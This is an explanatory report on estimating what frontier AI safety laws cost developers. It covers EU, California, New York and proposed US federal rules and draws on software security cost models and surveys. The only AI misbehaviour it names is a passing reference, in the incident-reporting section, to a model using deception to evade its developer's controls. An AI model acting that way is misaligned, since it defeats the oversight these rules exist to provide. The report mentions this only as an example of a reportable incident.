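# What safety, security and privacy rules have cost software developers, and what that implies for AI safety rules

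## What a compliance cost estimate measures

Compliance cost is what a rule costs the people who have to follow it. Governments commonly estimate it before they adopt a rule. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* recounts that US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. Legislators are now writing safety rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. Nobody has long experience of what these rules cost to follow, but software developers have worked for decades under security requirements, safety certification and privacy law, and researchers have recorded some of what that cost them.

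Suppose a law requires a developer, before releasing a model, to test it for dangerous abilities, document the results, protect the model's files against theft, and let an outside reviewer check the work. Someone on a committee's staff, in an agency, or in the developer's finance department then has to estimate the cost.

Compliance cost is what a developer spends or forgoes because of a rule, beyond a baseline of what it would have done anyway. It leaves out some spending on tests, documents, security and review, because a developer would do some of that work with no law at all. The EPA (2017), the US environmental regulator, defines a baseline as the best assessment of the world without the proposed rule. In an example from the OECD (2014), an organisation of mostly rich countries, a thousand firms file a quarterly report that costs $200 each time, and a new rule makes the report monthly.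 The firms' yearly spending on reports rises from $800,000 to $2.4 million, so the rule costs them $1.6 million a year. The cost is zero if a rule requires only what firms would do anyway. PM&C's *Regulatory Burden Measurement Framework* (2026), the Australian government's costing manual, gives the example of a law that makes every airport put up a perimeter fence when airports already do so.

The OECD describes two mistakes officials can make in setting a baseline. They may assume that today's practice would continue unchanged without the rule, when they should estimate how it would have developed. This is a serious mistake in an industry that changes its methods every few months. Officials may also overrate today's practice, because the firms that take part in consultations tend to be well run, and this makes the rule look cheaper than it is.

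Studies of software often report the cost of a requirement as added effort, meaning the extra working time as a percentage of the effort without the requirement. Others give an effort multiplier, the number by which that baseline is multiplied, so a multiplier of 1.5 means 50% added effort.

### Kinds of cost

Some compliance costs fall once, usually at the start, and others recur every year or with every model. To combine them, an estimator has to decide how long the rule will last, and that choice can change the annual cost considerably. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had costed the EU's proposed AI law for the European Commission. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) estimates that a new quality management system (a documented set of procedures for controlling how a company builds its products) costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. PM&C spreads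 start-up costs evenly over ten years by default, which brings the upper estimate to €104,400 a year, including upkeep. If legislators rewrote the rule after three years and companies had to start again, the same system would cost €181,400 a year. Under OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, US agencies assume that a rule lasts forever unless they can give a specific reason to think otherwise.

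Some compliance costs are fixed, while others rise with the size of the company or the number of its models. The cost of a quality management system is largely fixed, and CEPS notes that it falls for later products once the system exists. So a percentage cost observed at a fifty-person software firm will probably be too high for the same paperwork at a company with thousands of staff.

These are all direct costs for staff time, equipment and outside services. The cost of delay is the income or advantage that a developer loses because a release waits for a required step. This cost also depends on the baseline. In PM&C's example, a company waits six months for approval to sell a product. If it could have started selling on the day it applied, it loses six months of sales. If it needed four of those months to get ready anyway, it loses two. Likewise, a month of outside review adds no delay cost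 if engineers are still preparing the launch during that month. PM&C counts delay only when a business is waiting for government action. That is too narrow for AI, because a developer that must finish its own tests before release can lose weeks without any official being involved.

PM&C also leaves out fines, fees paid to government and effects on competition. A company's own budget would include the fees.

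### Adding up tasks, or looking at past cases

The obvious way to estimate compliance costs is to list the tasks and price them. PM&C's formula for staff costs multiplies the hours a task takes by the hourly cost of the staff, how often they do it, how many of them do it and how many firms must comply. Officials like this method because every item is open to challenge. It also tends to produce estimates that are too low. The OECD gives a convincing reason, which is that nobody's working day divides completely into tasks, so the hours assigned to tasks add up to less than the hours the company pays for.

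*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that the job would take between 18 and 30 months. When asked how long similar teams had taken, the team's curriculum expert said that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team continued and took eight years.

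The guesses came from what Kahneman called the inside view, which relies on the details of the case at hand. The expert's second answer came from the outside view, which ignores those details and looks at what happened in comparable cases. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, helped turn the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster picks a reference class, a group of past cases similar to the new one, and finds its base rate, meaning the typical cost and spread in that group. The forecaster then places the new case in the middle of that spread unless there is good reason to put it elsewhere.

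This method has a good record, with exceptions. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles, and most of the comparisons it describes favour the method over conventional forecasts. A study of Icelandic roads found no pressing need for it, since the forecasts there were already fairly accurate. Another, on construction projects, found that it did better than other methods only when the past cases closely resembled the new one. Some scholars also blame overruns mainly on complexity and honest error rather than optimism. Whatever the cause of the overruns, a record of what similar work cost is still useful for estimating the cost of a rule.

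For frontier AI, the main difficulty is finding past cases that are similar enough. Flyvbjerg concedes that a reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. A broad class, such as all software written under a security standard, includes plenty of cases, but many are only loosely relevant, and a class limited to tests of large AI models for dangerous abilities has hardly any cases.

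A careful estimator therefore does both. Cantarelli and colleagues describe one way to combine the two views, in which the base rate serves as a starting belief and the detailed estimate then shifts it. Each figure gets a weight equal to one over the square of its uncertainty. Suppose past cases centre on 30% added effort, give or take 20 points, while the task list comes to 10%, give or take 10. The list gets four times the weight, and the combined estimate is 14%. But people who draw up task lists are usually too sure of them. Give the list the same 20-point uncertainty as the past cases and the answer rises to 20%. (In simulated decisions, one study in the review found, a combination of this kind had a smaller error than either forecast alone.)

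### The formula

Software studies supply percentages of effort, and a developer's budget contains much besides software work. The following formula connects the two:

> **Cost of the rule** = the sum, over all spending categories, of (share of total spending × fraction in scope × added effort × fraction not already done) + cost of delay

The share of total spending is the fraction of the budget spent on a category, such as research staff, computing or security. An estimator needs this factor because a percentage increase in one category does not apply to the whole budget. For example, a documentation rule that adds 20% to engineers' working time does not add 20% to spending on chips.

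The fraction in scope is the part of the category that the rule covers, since a law may apply only to the largest models or only to those a company releases to the public. Added effort is estimated from the reference class and adjusted using the task list. The fraction not already done excludes the baseline, so a developer that already does 40% of the required work has 60% left to pay for. If a category makes up 20% of spending, half of it is in scope, the requirement adds 30% to the effort, and 60% of the work remains, the compliance cost for that category is 1.8% of total spending.

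A compliance cost estimate can be far too high if it ignores how many systems a rule covers and how much of the required work companies already do. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which Mueller wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the EU's AI law, used numbers from a CEPS study. CEPS replied that he seemed to have applied its 17% compliance cost to all European spending on AI. The 17% was meant only for systems that the law classed as high-risk, which CEPS assumed were about 10% of the total, and only for companies that did none of the required work already. Counting only that 10% would reduce €31 billion to about €3 billion, before subtracting the cost of work that companies already do.

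CEPS was right about the arithmetic, but the two missing factors were open to dispute. CEPS granted that researchers could challenge the 10%. The other factor, existing practice, was harder to settle. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left out the cost of quality management systems because most companies making AI already had them, while Mueller counted it. Mueller also asked, in Tech Monitor, why the law was needed if companies already did the work. The Commission answered that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' good will. Both points are valid. A rule costs less when companies already do what it requires, but it also achieves less, at least for companies that would have continued anyway.

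Some studies measure added effort against developers who did nothing beforehand, and others against ordinary good practice. Percentages from the second kind already exclude the baseline work, so an estimator who applies the last factor to them will subtract that work twice and accidentally halve or quarter the estimated cost.

### Percent of what?

The result is a percentage of some total, and the choice of total can change the impression completely. Take an invented developer for which a rule costs $50 million a year:

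| Total used as the denominator | Amount | The rule's cost as a share |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | $500 million | 10% |
| Yearly research spending | $5 billion | 1% |
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | 0.25% |
| Yearly chip purchases | $50 billion | 0.1% |

Every row is correct, but the right one to use depends on the question. Yearly research spending is the natural choice for judging how far a rule slows the work, and revenue for judging whether the company can afford it. A single training run suits costs that recur with each model. Almost any safety rule looks trivial next to chip purchases, which are a poor guide to the burden on a security team that cannot find enough engineers. The choice of comparison also matters in Mueller's smaller-scale example, where €400,000 in compliance costs is 4% of turnover but about 40% of profits for a firm with €10 million in turnover.

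Even "the cost of a training run" has no settled meaning. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) object to the often-quoted $6 million cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 because it omits the computing used for another model that they say helped to train it. Their definition of development leaves out staff pay and hardware purchases. A rule that mostly costs staff time would look very large beside either total.

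### Who wants the number

Legislatures ask for cost estimates when they weigh a bill, and agencies produce them as part of cost-benefit analysis. Australia requires one with every formal impact analysis. In the United States, the estimates now also count toward a regulatory budget. A 2025 executive order tells agencies to remove ten regulations for each new one and to keep the net cost of new and repealed rules well below zero (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Behind the $211.8 Billion*, 2026). Agencies therefore benefit from low estimates for the rules they add and high estimates for the rules they remove.

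Companies need an accurate figure for their own budgets but have reason to publish a high one, since a government may drop a rule that looks too expensive. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an industry case for postponing the AI Act published in The Parliament Magazine, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE put the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year. A large developer might even welcome a rule with high fixed costs if its smaller rivals could not afford them. Campaigners for a rule lean towards low figures, the OECD notes, and so may the regulators who drafted it. The OECD recommends collecting estimates from several sides and checking the components of each.

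### The order of work

1. Write down what the rule requires, task by task, and whom it covers. The OECD gives the count of affected parties high priority, because large errors are likelier there than in the cost per firm.
2. Establish the baseline: what developers do now, and what they would probably do next year without the rule.
3. Choose the reference class and record its base rate and spread. It is better to do this before pricing any task, so that the task list does not influence the choice of cases.
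4. Price the tasks one by one, and reconcile the total with the base rate.
5. Multiply the factors in each spending category, sum the categories and add the cost of delay.
6. Change the least certain factors and see how far the answer moves. PM&C wants a single figure and takes the midpoint of any range, which hides a good deal when a few past cases were ruinously expensive.
7. State the result against a named denominator.
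8. Once the rule is in force, compare the forecast cost with the observed cost, the one that somebody measures afterwards.

The OECD expects officials to go through this process more than once, and gives an example from the Australian state of Victoria, where a draft rule required regular tests of medical equipment that emits radiation. In the first costing, dental X-ray machines accounted for much of the expense because there were so many of them. Officials then assessed the risk from those machines, found it fairly small, and took them out of the rule.

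## Listing what the rule requires and what developers already do

The first step of the estimate is to turn a law into a list of tasks. For frontier AI, the European Union and California have rules in force as of early December 2026, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Members of Congress have put forward three competing federal proposals, none of which is law.

### The laws

CEPS and Mueller were arguing about the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Frontier AI developers are mainly subject to a separate part of the Act, on general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also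 assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Other duties apply to general-purpose models more widely: technical documentation, information for companies that build products on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

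The Act describes those duties too generally for anyone to estimate their cost. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework explaining how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and normally sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release. It also brings in independent evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model closely resembles one it has already shown to be safe. It has to send a first report on a serious incident within two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers produced by training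 that are needed to run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model, send California summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. SB 53 does not require a particular test or an outside audit. Each developer writes its own standard, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. The cost of complying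 is hard to estimate because some of the required work depends on what each company chose to promise.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to match California's law closely. The main differences are that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to receive them.

### The federal proposals

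The federal texts have changed every few weeks. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, unveiled a 269-page draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the bill, the July version covered safety frameworks, reports on new models and incident reporting. It would also have licensed outside organisations to verify developers' claims and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, even one used only internally. According to another commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, all developers would have to file reports, and large ones would also have to publish a framework,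 undergo an annual audit and register.

The official summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later substantial modification of the model. The higher tiers depend on how much a company and its affiliates spent on AI development over the previous 36 months, while California's SB 53 uses revenue. A young company with a large computing budget and few customers could therefore escape most of SB 53 and still fall into an upper federal tier. In September, LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB9925* still listed the July bill as waiting in a House committee.

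Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger proposals have joined it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three as they stood on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte is not formally on it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

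The SAFE AI Act would go further. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, hold models to government standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released the text as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. When they published an outline two weeks earlier, one of them, Don Beyer, said they were still seeking input from experts (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs). An estimate based on this draft will probably need to be redone.

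### Seven kinds of duty

Most of what these texts require falls into seven kinds of duty: publishing a framework, testing for dangerous capabilities, documenting models, reporting incidents, securing weights, admitting outside evaluators and obtaining approval before release. Some of these duties take staff time, some take computing, and some delay the release of a finished model by weeks.

Frameworks, documentation and incident reports take almost only staff time, mostly from researchers who know the results and lawyers who check the wording. A framework is mostly written once and then revised regularly, while documentation is needed for every model. The work of incident reporting is harder to forecast because the number of reports depends on what counts as an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June federal draft with the California and New York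 laws. It finds that the draft did not require actual harm, such as a death or loss of property, before an event became a "critical safety incident", a difference that would produce more reports. The draft also left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, which the state laws include, and this would reduce the number of reports.

Such definitions can stay unsettled for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later nobody has settled which incidents are "critical" enough to report. Until a definition is settled, an estimator can only assume a low and a high number of reports and calculate the cost for each.

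Testing for dangerous capabilities uses all three resources. Testers want to know what a model can do at its best, so they give it tools, let it try each task many times and sometimes train it further on the task. This takes computing that the developer could have used for research or customers. Specialists in fields such as biology and computer security have to write the tasks and judge the answers. The tests also need a model close to the final version, so they happen in the last weeks before release. The EU Code gives at least 20 working days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations.

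Securing weights takes staff time and equipment for as long as the weights are worth stealing. Strict access controls also slow down the researchers who work with the files every day, an effect that is easy to leave out of a task list.

Outside evaluators bring their own staff, but the developer's engineers have to set up the evaluators' access, answer their questions and check their reports for confidential material. The tests also use the developer's computing power. Evaluators need not delay a release if they work alongside the company throughout the year, but they can if a law requires their verdict first.

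The main burden of requiring approval before release is delay, and a small drafting detail, such as a deadline for the agency, can greatly change how long the delay lasts. The Institute for Security and Technology commented on a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing. Under the proposal, CAISI could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have gone ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute objected that such a requirement has force only if the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. The deadline also limits the delay that a cost estimate has to include. Under a licensing law with no deadline, the delay depends on how many reviewers the agency can hire, which nobody can know in advance.

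When the check happens also matters. Developers use new models in their own work before they sell them, so a check before internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act, could delay research as well as sales.

That bill's power to limit the growth of capabilities does not fit any of the seven kinds. A developer under such a limit might spend less on staff and computing than before, but it would lose progress it could otherwise have made. A list of tasks cannot capture that loss, so an estimator has to treat it as a cost of delay.

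### What the leading developers already do

The largest companies already do much of the work on this list. Anthropic published a framework for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. Most of these companies also publish a "system card" with a major model, which reports how they tested the model and what they found.

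Outside evaluators' access to AI developers has grown quickly this autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

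The White House has also obtained promises from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX), which signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. They were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

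The accord had no dates at first, but the companies have since accepted the deadlines listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

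Even approval before release has a partial precedent. According to Roll Call, an executive order signed shortly before the June draft appeared set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

| Duty | Where it appears | What it mainly uses | Common practice among leading developers? |
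|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | SB 53, RAISE, FRONTIER, SAFE; the EU Code requires a written one | Staff time | Yes |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | EU Act and Code, MONITOR, SAFE; SB 53 and RAISE through the developer's own framework | Computing, staff time, calendar time | Yes, with tests the developer chooses |
| Document each model | EU Act and Code, SB 53, RAISE, FRONTIER | Staff time | Yes, mostly as system cards |
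| Report incidents | EU Act and Code, SB 53, RAISE, FRONTIER, SAFE | Staff time at short notice | Partly; companies disclose some incidents |
| Secure model weights | EU Act and Code; SB 53 and RAISE through the framework | Staff time, equipment | Yes, to a level that outsiders can rarely check |
| Admit outside evaluators | EU Code, FRONTIER, MONITOR, SAFE | Staff time, some computing; calendar time if before release | Increasingly, on terms the developer negotiates |
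| Obtain approval before release | MONITOR; SAFE gives a power to block | Calendar time | No, though voluntary federal reviews exist |

A duty marked "yes" in the last column can still add costs. A company can skip a voluntary test when it is short of time, but under a legal duty it has to finish every test and keep records to prove it. The agreements with METR and the other assessors also leave the developer some control over what is published, and a licensed verifier or a government evaluator might not accept such terms. So nearly every duty involves some work that developers don't already do, and the share of new work is larger outside the leading group. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that Congress has to pass a law requiring independent monitors at every company. For a company that has never hosted one, nearly all of the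 cost would be new.

### Whether the law causes the cost of a voluntary practice

If a law requires a developer to do something it already does by choice, then on one view the law causes none of the cost of doing it. This follows from the definition of compliance cost. On this view, if a developer already does 80% of the required work, the law causes only the cost of the remaining 20%.

The opposing view is that the law should be charged with the full cost of a practice it requires, even if developers already follow it, because a company can stop a voluntary practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, made this point with other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders, saying that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The fraction of the cost attributed to the law then becomes 1, and this alone makes the estimate five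 times as high. If a developer already does 95% of what a duty requires, counting the full cost gives an estimate twenty times as high as counting only the added cost. The two estimates are nearly the same for approval before release, because developers do little of this already.

There is good evidence that companies retreat from their safety commitments. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped a pledge to halt training whenever it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The political climate changes too. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models in 2023 and governments gathered that year for a summit on AI safety, but the US federal government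 later actively opposed state attempts to regulate the same models. By autumn 2026 Congress was drafting licensing bills. Today's practice is therefore a weak guide to what a company would do over the next five years without a law.

But a company that could drop a practice might keep it, so attributing the whole cost to the law goes too far. An estimator can instead assign a probability to the company dropping the practice. Suppose the developer that already does 80% of the work would, without a law, have a 10% chance (an invented figure) of abandoning the practice each year, starting with the first. Averaged over five years, the practice would still be in place about 74% of the time. The developer would then have done 59% of the work without the law, and the law causes the remaining 41%. That is about twice the 20% share if the practice were certain to continue, and well under half of the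 100% share if it were certain to end.

The period an estimate covers matters as much as the probability that companies would continue a practice without the law. A finance department budgeting for next year can reasonably treat existing practice as the baseline, but a legislative analyst costing a permanent law should not, because the law's main effect may be to stop companies from abandoning the practice later. The analyst should measure the law's benefits against the same baseline as its costs.

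Companies' expectations about future rules complicate this further. The September accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and companies that expect a legal duty may start early to shape it or to avoid something stricter. If a developer hires an auditor this December mainly because it expects Congress to require one, the prospect of regulation caused part of the expense even though no federal law exists. That expense still shouldn't be assigned to any one bill, since the company will have spent the money whether or not the bill passes.

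Existing laws belong in the baseline as well. A developer that operates in California and sells in Europe already has to write a framework, document its models and report incidents. For that developer, the matching duties in a federal bill would mostly add another recipient and another format, while embedded evaluators or a licence would be almost entirely new. The July FRONTIER Act might have saved some work, since it would have stopped states from passing new rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The current bills leave stronger state laws in force, so a developer might have to file several versions of the same report.

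This also means that the cost of each law depends on the order in which legislatures passed the laws. If writing a framework takes 100 days of work and adapting it for a second government takes 10, California's law, passed first, adds 100 days and New York's adds 10. Had New York acted first, the figures would be reversed. The total is 110 days either way, so an estimate of the rules' combined cost should compare having all of them with having none.

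## Added effort from software security requirements

Several duties in the AI laws resemble existing software security rules. Governments and large customers have long required suppliers to test their software against attack, document how they built it and let outsiders check it. The cost of that work is a natural first comparison for estimating the cost of the AI rules.

Early estimates of the added cost of secure development vary widely. *Costing the Development of Secure Systems* (Boehm, Colbert and colleagues, 2004) lists three. A 1988 paper put very highly secure software at eight times the cost of ordinary software, and a cost model from the 1990s used a factor of 3.43. A 2002 article about a commercial system reported that secure development had reduced the overall cost. Some of this spread probably comes from differences in how strict the requirements were and how much of the software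 they covered, but much of it reflects how little anyone had measured.

### How COCOMO II counts security

Most later estimates build on COCOMO II, a formula for predicting how much work a software project will take. The name is short for Constructive Cost Model. Barry Boehm, a software engineer, published the first version in 1981, and researchers at the USC Center for Software Engineering, which he directed, later updated it. The formula is:

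> **Effort** = A × size^E × (product of the effort multipliers)

Effort is in person-months and size is in thousands of lines of code. The constant A is 2.94. The exponent E is usually a little above 1 (about 1.1 for a typical project) because people on bigger projects spend more of their time coordinating. Each of the 17 effort multipliers stands for one condition, such as the complexity of the product or the skill of the programmers, and equals 1 when that condition is average. A typical program of 100,000 lines therefore takes 2.94 × 100^1.1, or about 466 person-months.

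*Estimating the Cost of Securing Software Applications* (Clark, 2017) explains that security affects this formula in two places. Some requirements add features, such as logins, access controls, encryption and audit logs, which increase the size of the code. Others add work on code that the project needs anyway, such as analysing how an attacker might get in, having independent reviewers read the code, or hiring people to try to break it. These raise an effort multiplier. A strict rule usually does both, and the formula multiplies the two effects.

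The share of the software that a requirement covers can matter more than how strict the requirement is. Boehm and colleagues give an example with made-up multipliers and an exponent of 1. An application has a million lines of ordinary code plus 10,000 lines of "trusted" code that enforces the security rules, and only the trusted code needs twice the usual effort. Total effort rises from 1,010 units to 1,020, or about 1%. Even the strictest grade in the example, with a multiplier of 7, adds only about 6%. If all the code needed twice the effort, the total would rise by 100%. The cost formula includes this share as the "fraction in scope" factor, and a multiplier is of little use without it.

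An estimator also has to avoid counting the same work twice, because security work overlaps with COCOMO II's existing multipliers for required reliability and documentation. Boehm and colleagues proposed restricting those multipliers when the new security multiplier is used.

### The published multipliers

*Costs of Secure Software Development* (Boehm and Venson, 2020) collects the models that estimate how much effort security adds. One of them, COSECMO, uses the Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The levels run from 1 to 7. At EAL 1, evaluators mostly test whether the product does what its maker says. At EAL 4, they also examine its design and look for vulnerabilities, and at EAL 7, the developer has to verify the design mathematically. A higher level means more thorough checking, but the product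 itself may be no more secure.

| Model | Cost of security | Where the figures came from | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOMO II security extension (2003) | Multiplier from 0.94 (low) through 1.02 (nominal) to 1.75 (extra high) | Expert opinion | None |
| COSECMO (2008) | Added effort of 20–80% at EAL 3, 50–200% at EAL 4, 125–500% at EAL 5, 313–1,250% at EAL 6 and 781–3,125% at EAL 7 | Expert opinion, with two inputs from a company | None |
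| Function-point extension (2010) | Up to 5% more size | Survey of developers | None |
| Weapon-systems model (2014) | Multiplier of 1.87 for high security | Expert opinion and 73 data points | Cross-validation |
| Secure operating systems model (2015) | Multiplier from 1.25–1.5 (high) to 3.0–3.75 (super high) | Expert opinion | Case study |

In the first model, the added effort depends on the developer's starting grade. Going from the lowest grade to the highest multiplies effort by 1.86. For a developer already at the nominal grade, which has a multiplier of 1.02, reaching the highest grade adds 72% and reaching "high" adds only 25%.

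The largest figure in the table, 3,125%, deserves very little weight. Apart from rounding, each range in COSECMO is exactly 2.5 times the one before it, with the low end rising from 20% to 781% and the high end from 80% to 3,125%. Measuring projects would not produce such a regular series, so the modellers seem to have chosen a range for EAL 3 and multiplied it by 2.5 for each of the four levels above. It is also somewhat unclear what the figure means. Boehm and Venson give the ratio between COSECMO's highest and lowest effort as 31.25, but adding 3,125% would make it 32.25. The difference is trivial for a figure this large, but the same confusion at EAL 3 would turn 80% added effort into a multiplier of 0.8, which is a reduction in effort.

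The weapon-systems model has the best evidence, since it draws on 73 data points as well as opinion. Its makers also cross-validated it by fitting it to some of the data and checking its predictions against the rest, so Boehm and Venson are a little harsh in saying that nobody has properly validated any of these models with industry data. But cross-validation tests a model's overall predictions, and a model can predict total effort well while getting the share due to security wrong. That could happen here because weapon projects with high security needs are probably also more complex and more closely supervised. The model has only one step, from ordinary to high security, so it can't estimate the effort that stricter requirements would add.

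The operating-system and function-point models are hard to compare with the others. An operating system is unusually hard to secure because every program on the machine depends on it. The function-point model measures size by what the software does for its users, and covers only a small adjustment to that size.

### What practitioners report

*The Impact of Software Security Practices on Development Effort* (Venson, 2019) describes a survey meant to find out how much effort developers put into security in practice. Venson, then a doctoral student working with Boehm, drew 908 people at random from the 2,012 members of a LinkedIn group for people interested in software security. She removed recruiters and sales staff and messaged the remaining 808, with a prize draw to encourage replies. She got 110 complete responses (13.6%) from 29 countries.

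The questions covered 13 practices, including threat modelling (working out how someone might attack the software), security testing and staff training. Respondents reported how often they applied each practice on a project and how much effort it took each time. Venson multiplied frequency by effort and divided the result by one person's total effort on the project. The median share for new development was 20%. The most common practice was applying secure coding standards, which just over half of respondents did daily.

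If security takes 20 of every 100 hours on a project, it adds 25% to the other 80 hours of work. That 25% includes security work the developer would have done without any requirement, so here the estimator does have to subtract existing practice. The survey is better evidence about that baseline than about the cost of a rule, because many of the developers were already putting considerable effort into security.

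The figure may be too high for software in general. People who join a security group probably work on projects that take security seriously, and those who answer a long questionnaire about it probably care even more. Venson's margin of error of about nine points covers only random sampling error, not differences between the 110 people who replied and the roughly 700 who did not. Respondents also answered from memory, and because the 13 practices overlap, they could easily have counted some hours twice.

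In the survey, teams had planned the security practices only partly or not at all on more than 40% of projects. One respondent complained that people treat security as something to add once the programming is finished, "so it happens to delay the project a lot". Several others described managers who put features and delivery dates first. In *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), an interview study of the German software industry, interviewees named higher cost more often than any other obstacle, and it still sometimes led companies to postpone or reduce security work.

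For *Secure Software Development Levels and Costs*, Boehm and Venson (2020) asked experts how effort grows as security becomes stricter. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. They recruited from the same LinkedIn group. Seventeen people took part in the first round and 14 in the second, with an average of about 11 years' experience in both secure development and software estimation.

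The researchers decided against EALs, which were designed for certifying finished products, because they wanted a scale for a development team's practices. Their scale runs from level 0 to 4. In a draft, a team at the lowest level does no threat modelling and runs penetration tests only occasionally. A team in the middle models generic attackers and commissions a penetration test for every release. At the highest level, a dedicated science team develops new attack methods to test the software against.

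The experts estimated how many times more effort the top level takes than the bottom one, for three groups of practices:

| Group of practices | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | 1.5 | 1.957 | 1.093 |
| Coding and tools | 1.4 | 2.046 | 1.193 |
| Verification and validation | 1.75 | 2.561 | 2.335 |
| All three multiplied together | 3.675 | 10.256 | |

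The same experts' answers imply that the strictest security practices take either 3.7 or 10.3 times the effort, with the higher figure coming from the means. A few experts gave very high answers, which raised each mean, and multiplying three of these means together raised the result much more. The experts disagreed most about verification and validation. With 14 experts, 13 answers near 1.9 and one near 10.7 would produce its mean and standard deviation.

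The median is the better choice here because the spread comes from experts disagreeing about a typical project. If the spread came from costs varying between projects, the mean would be better, since a budget should allow for the expensive ones. But one expert's extreme guess is not evidence that one project in 14 costs five times as much. The dissenting experts might still be right, and only data from real projects could settle that.

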